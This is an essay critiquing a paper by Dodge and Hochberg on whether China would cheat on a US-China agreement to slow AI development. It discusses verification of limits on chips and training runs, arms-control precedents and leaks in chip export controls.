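Only the trade comparison is about China. It gives some reason to expect selective compliance, and the point about courts is serious, since an American company that broke the rules would face lawsuits and whistleblowers that a Chinese company might not. But arms control has different remedies from trade rules, because a country that discovers a secret data centre can restart its own programme without first winning a court case.

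The German example was a failure of enforcement rather than detection, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other parties knew about the violations and lacked the will to punish them. Russia's 9M729 missile would have been a better example for them, because Moscow designed the tests to hide the breach. The United States still found out, but it took years to do so and did not get the missile destroyed. The most relevant case for China is the American charge that it carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020, for which the public evidence is inconclusive.

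There is also little sign of the strong preference. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's action plan of July 2025 and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, but by their own description these concern cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks. Neither would cap what Chinese or American labs may build. If Beijing had wanted a limit it could secretly ignore, it could easily have welcomed the one in Amodei's essay of September 2026. Guo talked about fear-mongering instead. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that Beijing disliked the chip controls that came with the proposal and would respond differently to a treaty without them. That is possible, and only an actual offer would test it.

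Dodge and Hochberg's argument that nobody could verify an agreement is stronger, but it goes too far. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. This is a good reason not to base an agreement on what models are used for, but it matters less for a limit on training runs or chips, which is what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed. They say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped either, yet they also want to deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools, which requires knowing where the chips are.

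Export controls on chips work badly at present. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These leaks would make an agreement harder to verify for the same reason that they weaken export controls, but inspectors working under an agreement could at least visit the data centres, which customs officers cannot do. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) collects methods from the academic literature, some of which a country could use without the other's help. The post is an explainer by a newcomer to the forum LessWrong and does not show that the methods would work together, but it was written to explain how hard a slowdown would be, not to promote one.

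Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle section of their paper. This disclosure covers the argument about verification but not the claim about cheating, which comes before that section.

China might well cheat if it expected to gain and to escape detection, and the same assumption applies to every state in the last section's models, including the United States. That is a reason to demand good monitoring before signing anything, but it gives much less support to the stronger claim that Beijing wants an agreement because it plans to break it.
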